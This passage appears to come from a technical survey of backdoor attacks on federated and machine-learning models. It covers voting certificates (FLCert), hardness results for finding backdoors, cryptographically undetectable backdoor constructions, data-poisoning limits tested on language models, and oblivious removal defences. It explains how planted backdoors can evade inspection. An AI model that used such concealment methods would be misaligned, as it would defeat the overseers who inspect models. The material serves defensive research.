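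The result that Xie and colleagues call a certificate covers only one form of attack. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put its certified accuracy at zero when even one malicious client can do anything, because such a client can change its data without limit.

### Voting among models from different groups

Cao, Jia and Gong's method gives a certificate that holds whatever the malicious clients do. The server draws many random groups of k clients from all n, trains a separate global model with each group, and decides the prediction for each input by a vote among the models. A malicious client can affect only the models it helps to train, though it may control those completely.

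Let c be the chance that a random group contains none of the m malicious clients:

c = (n−m choose k) / (n choose k)

In the worst case, every model from a group with a malicious client switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up. The winner loses a share 1 − c of the votes and the runner-up gains the same share, so the prediction cannot change if the winner's lead is greater than 2(1 − c).

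If five of 100 clients are malicious, a group of ten contains none of them with probability 0.58. To guarantee the prediction, the top label must therefore lead the runner-up by more than 83 percentage points. If 95% of the models predict "cat" and 5% predict "bird", the lead is 90 points, and even the worst attack leaves "cat" ahead by about 53% to 47%. With 20 malicious clients, only about 10% of groups are clean, and the required lead would be 181 points, which is more than the maximum possible lead of 100.

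The guarantee no longer holds once half the groups contain a malicious client, which happens well before half the clients are malicious. With smaller groups, the guarantee holds against more malicious clients, but each model learns from less data. The table assumes 100 clients and a unanimous vote across all possible groups.

| Clients per group | Groups free of 5 malicious clients | Groups free of 20 malicious clients | Most malicious clients covered |
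|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 49 |
| 2 | 90% | 64% | 29 |
| 5 | 77% | 32% | 12 |
| 10 | 58% | 10% | 6 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.7% | 3 |

Training a model on every possible group of clients is rarely feasible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten clients from 100, so the server trains models on a sample of groups and calculates a statistical lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote. Cao, Jia and Gong trained 500 models on handwritten digits, with 1,000 clients in groups of ten. They allowed a 0.1% chance that any of the bounds for the 10,000 test images would be wrong. At that confidence level, even if all 500 models agree, the server can conclude only that the winning label's true share is at least 96.8%.

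Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero with 61, or 6.1% of the total. Training a model on every possible group of clients would have raised that limit only to about 66. In a second test with 30 smartphone users in groups of two, the server could train a model on each of the 435 possible groups, and certified accuracy fell to zero with nine malicious users.

FLCert adds a version without random sampling. The server assigns each client to one fixed group according to its user ID, so m malicious clients can affect at most m groups. If 45 of 50 models choose "cat" and five choose "bird", each corrupted group can cut the 40-vote lead by two. The prediction therefore holds against 20 malicious clients, or 19 if the tie-breaking rule favours "bird". With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, certified accuracy on digits was 81% against 100 malicious clients.

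The random version of FLCert could not certify any CIFAR-10 prediction against even one malicious client, because the server trained only 20 models. At the confidence level used in these experiments, a unanimous vote of 20 models establishes only that the winning label's true share of the vote is at least 45%, which is less than a majority.

Cao and colleagues prove that the bound for random groups can't be improved without assumptions about how each group trains. The worst case is very pessimistic, since a group with one malicious client among ten might well resist that client's attack, especially if the group uses a filter. A tighter certificate would need a proof of how well that filter works.

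### What the vote leaves unprotected

A certified prediction is the one that the same clients would have produced if all of them had been honest, but it may still be wrong. If a trigger exploits a natural weakness, the honest models may also misclassify the triggered image, and the vote then certifies the wrong class. Such errors could be common, given how often the BackFed benchmark's tuned triggers worked before any poisoning.

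The certificate also depends on how many clients are malicious, which the server can't observe. The server can work out that a prediction holds against 20 malicious clients, but not whether there are 20 or 200. Cao and colleagues note that an attacker can use one powerful computer to simulate many fake smartphones.

To use the ensemble, an end-user may have to store 500 models and query them all for every input, although the models can run in parallel. Without attackers, the ensemble was less accurate than a single model trained by all the clients. Small groups also weaken the privacy that secure aggregation provides. In a group of two, each client can subtract its own update from the group's total to recover the other's.

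### Why finding a backdoor can be hard

An operator who has only one finished model can't use these votes and must examine the model itself. Several theorems limit what such an examination can achieve.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, link backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that fool even an honestly trained network. Suppose that changes no larger than ε make the network misclassify k particular inputs. The theorem shows that an attacker can instead change the weights of one layer so that the network makes the same mistakes on the unchanged inputs, without affecting its answers on the other examples. The size of the weight change is at most

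ε√k / ρ

where ρ is small if some examples produce nearly redundant activity in that layer. With ε = 0.5, k = 100 and ρ = 10, the bound is 0.5.

The theorem applies to fully connected networks and requires that no example's activations in the layer be a weighted sum of the other examples' activations. The layer therefore needs at least as many neurons as there are examples, which means 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorem doesn't show that a malicious client could steer the global model to the new weights. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that anyone can rule out backdoors in general without also solving adversarial examples.

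Wang and colleagues also prove that checking whether a network matches a given correct function on every possible input is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can do this for every network if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Trigger estimation only looks for one small pattern that works on most images, so the theorem doesn't rule out a search that succeeds on the networks people actually train.

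Another of their results is that searches that follow gradients can fail, because a network can be wrong only in a tiny region of possible inputs, with nothing elsewhere to guide the search there. For example, suppose a network misbehaves only when the average pixel brightness exceeds 0.75. If every pixel in a 1,024-pixel image is random, the chance of exceeding that brightness is below 10⁻⁵⁵, and outside the region the gradient can be exactly zero. Real patch backdoors are often easier to find because gradients on other inputs do help guide the search.

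### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to make a backdoor hard to find. One construction relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, while everyone else can check signatures but not forge them. A malicious trainer adds a signature checker to the network. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part, such as the least significant bits, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the network's output.

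Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, even with full access to the weights, so trigger estimation would fail. The defender might still notice the signature checker in the weights, because this construction doesn't hide it.

Two other constructions hide the backdoor from a defender who can inspect everything. They apply to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In the version with cosine neurons, adding one fixed pattern to any input reverses the network's yes-or-no answer. Trigger estimation looks for something close to this pattern, but the theorem rules out any efficient search that finds such patterns in backdoored networks and not in clean ones, because that search would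 tell the two apart.

| Construction | Hardness assumption | What the attacker must control | What the defender cannot do efficiently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker, any model | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | The network's structure and weights | Find an input on which the two models differ |
| Random cosine network | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case | The random first layer | Distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one |
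| Random ReLU network | Finding a planted clique (a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph) is hard on average | The random first layer | Distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one |

An efficient algorithm for the lattice problems would invalidate the guarantee for the cosine network, but the guarantee for the signature construction would still hold as long as any one-way function exists, because a trainer could switch to another signature scheme.

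### Whether one client has enough control

The attacker in these constructions is the trainer, whereas a malicious client in federated learning usually has much less control. The server chooses the network's structure and initial random weights, and averaging mixes the client's weights with everyone else's. In the cosine and ReLU constructions, an honest server would draw the random layer itself and could easily detect any change to it, because training does not modify that layer.

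The signature checker is a more realistic concern. Under plain averaging, a client can enlarge its update enough to replace most of the global model, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed with a single-round attack. Clipping updates makes this much harder. The client would also have to fit the checker into the existing network and keep it working while honest clients continue to train. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that further gradient training doesn't change, but their construction adds a layer, and a client can't add layers to the global model.

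The theory is more favourable to the defender if a client only poisons data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, a defender who has as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can recover it the same way.

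Kaneko tested this on four language models with inputs of 16 numbers. In the simple case, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides did no better than guessing, so the attackers could not use the rule even though the defenders had failed to learn it.

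The theorem doesn't cover a client that writes weights directly. It also assumes that the defender has representative labelled triggers, which trigger estimation is supposed to provide. In another experiment, all the words or strings in a trigger had to be present to activate the backdoor. With one or two strings, using an existing estimation method to propose likely triggers worked as well as having the true labels, but with ten, most runs failed. In federated learning, repeating the attacker's exact process would also require the honest clients to train again.

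### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its method infers the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to random inputs.

Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of a single number, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at 5. The defender queries the model at 1 and 3 and gets 4 and 10. The line through these points gives 16 at 5, regardless of the model's answer there. When the input consists of many numbers, the defender picks pairs of random points that lie on a line with the suspicious input, repeats the calculation for each pair and takes the median. Most pairs are reliable because the model is accurate on most inputs.

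A common alternative, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the suspicious input and combines the model's answers. But an attacker can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues' method instead uses random points spread over the whole range of inputs, where an accuracy test would catch an attacker who corrupted many answers.

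The proof holds however the attacker built the model, provided the model is accurate on average, which a defender can check with trusted labelled examples. It also makes a stronger assumption, that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitable structure, such as a shallow decision tree. Image labels are not close to a linear function of the pixels. The basic linear method also guarantees only that the error is at most 20n times the model's typical error, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is 61,440 times the typical error.

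In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study which kinds of model allow a defender to recognise a trigger at inference. In their game, the attacker chooses a function from a known class and a backdoored version that differs from it on few inputs. The defender receives one of the two functions and an input, and must decide whether the input activates a backdoor. The trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker can't design the backdoor around a convenient input.

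If neither side has computational limits, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier than learning for some classes, but impossible for classes rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, whose code hides how they work. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the impossibility result is a serious obstacle to any guarantee that covers all such networks. Kaneko points out that the result requires an attacker who chooses the function directly. A client that only poisons its data never chooses the function directly, but one that can overwrite the global model comes much closer to doing so.
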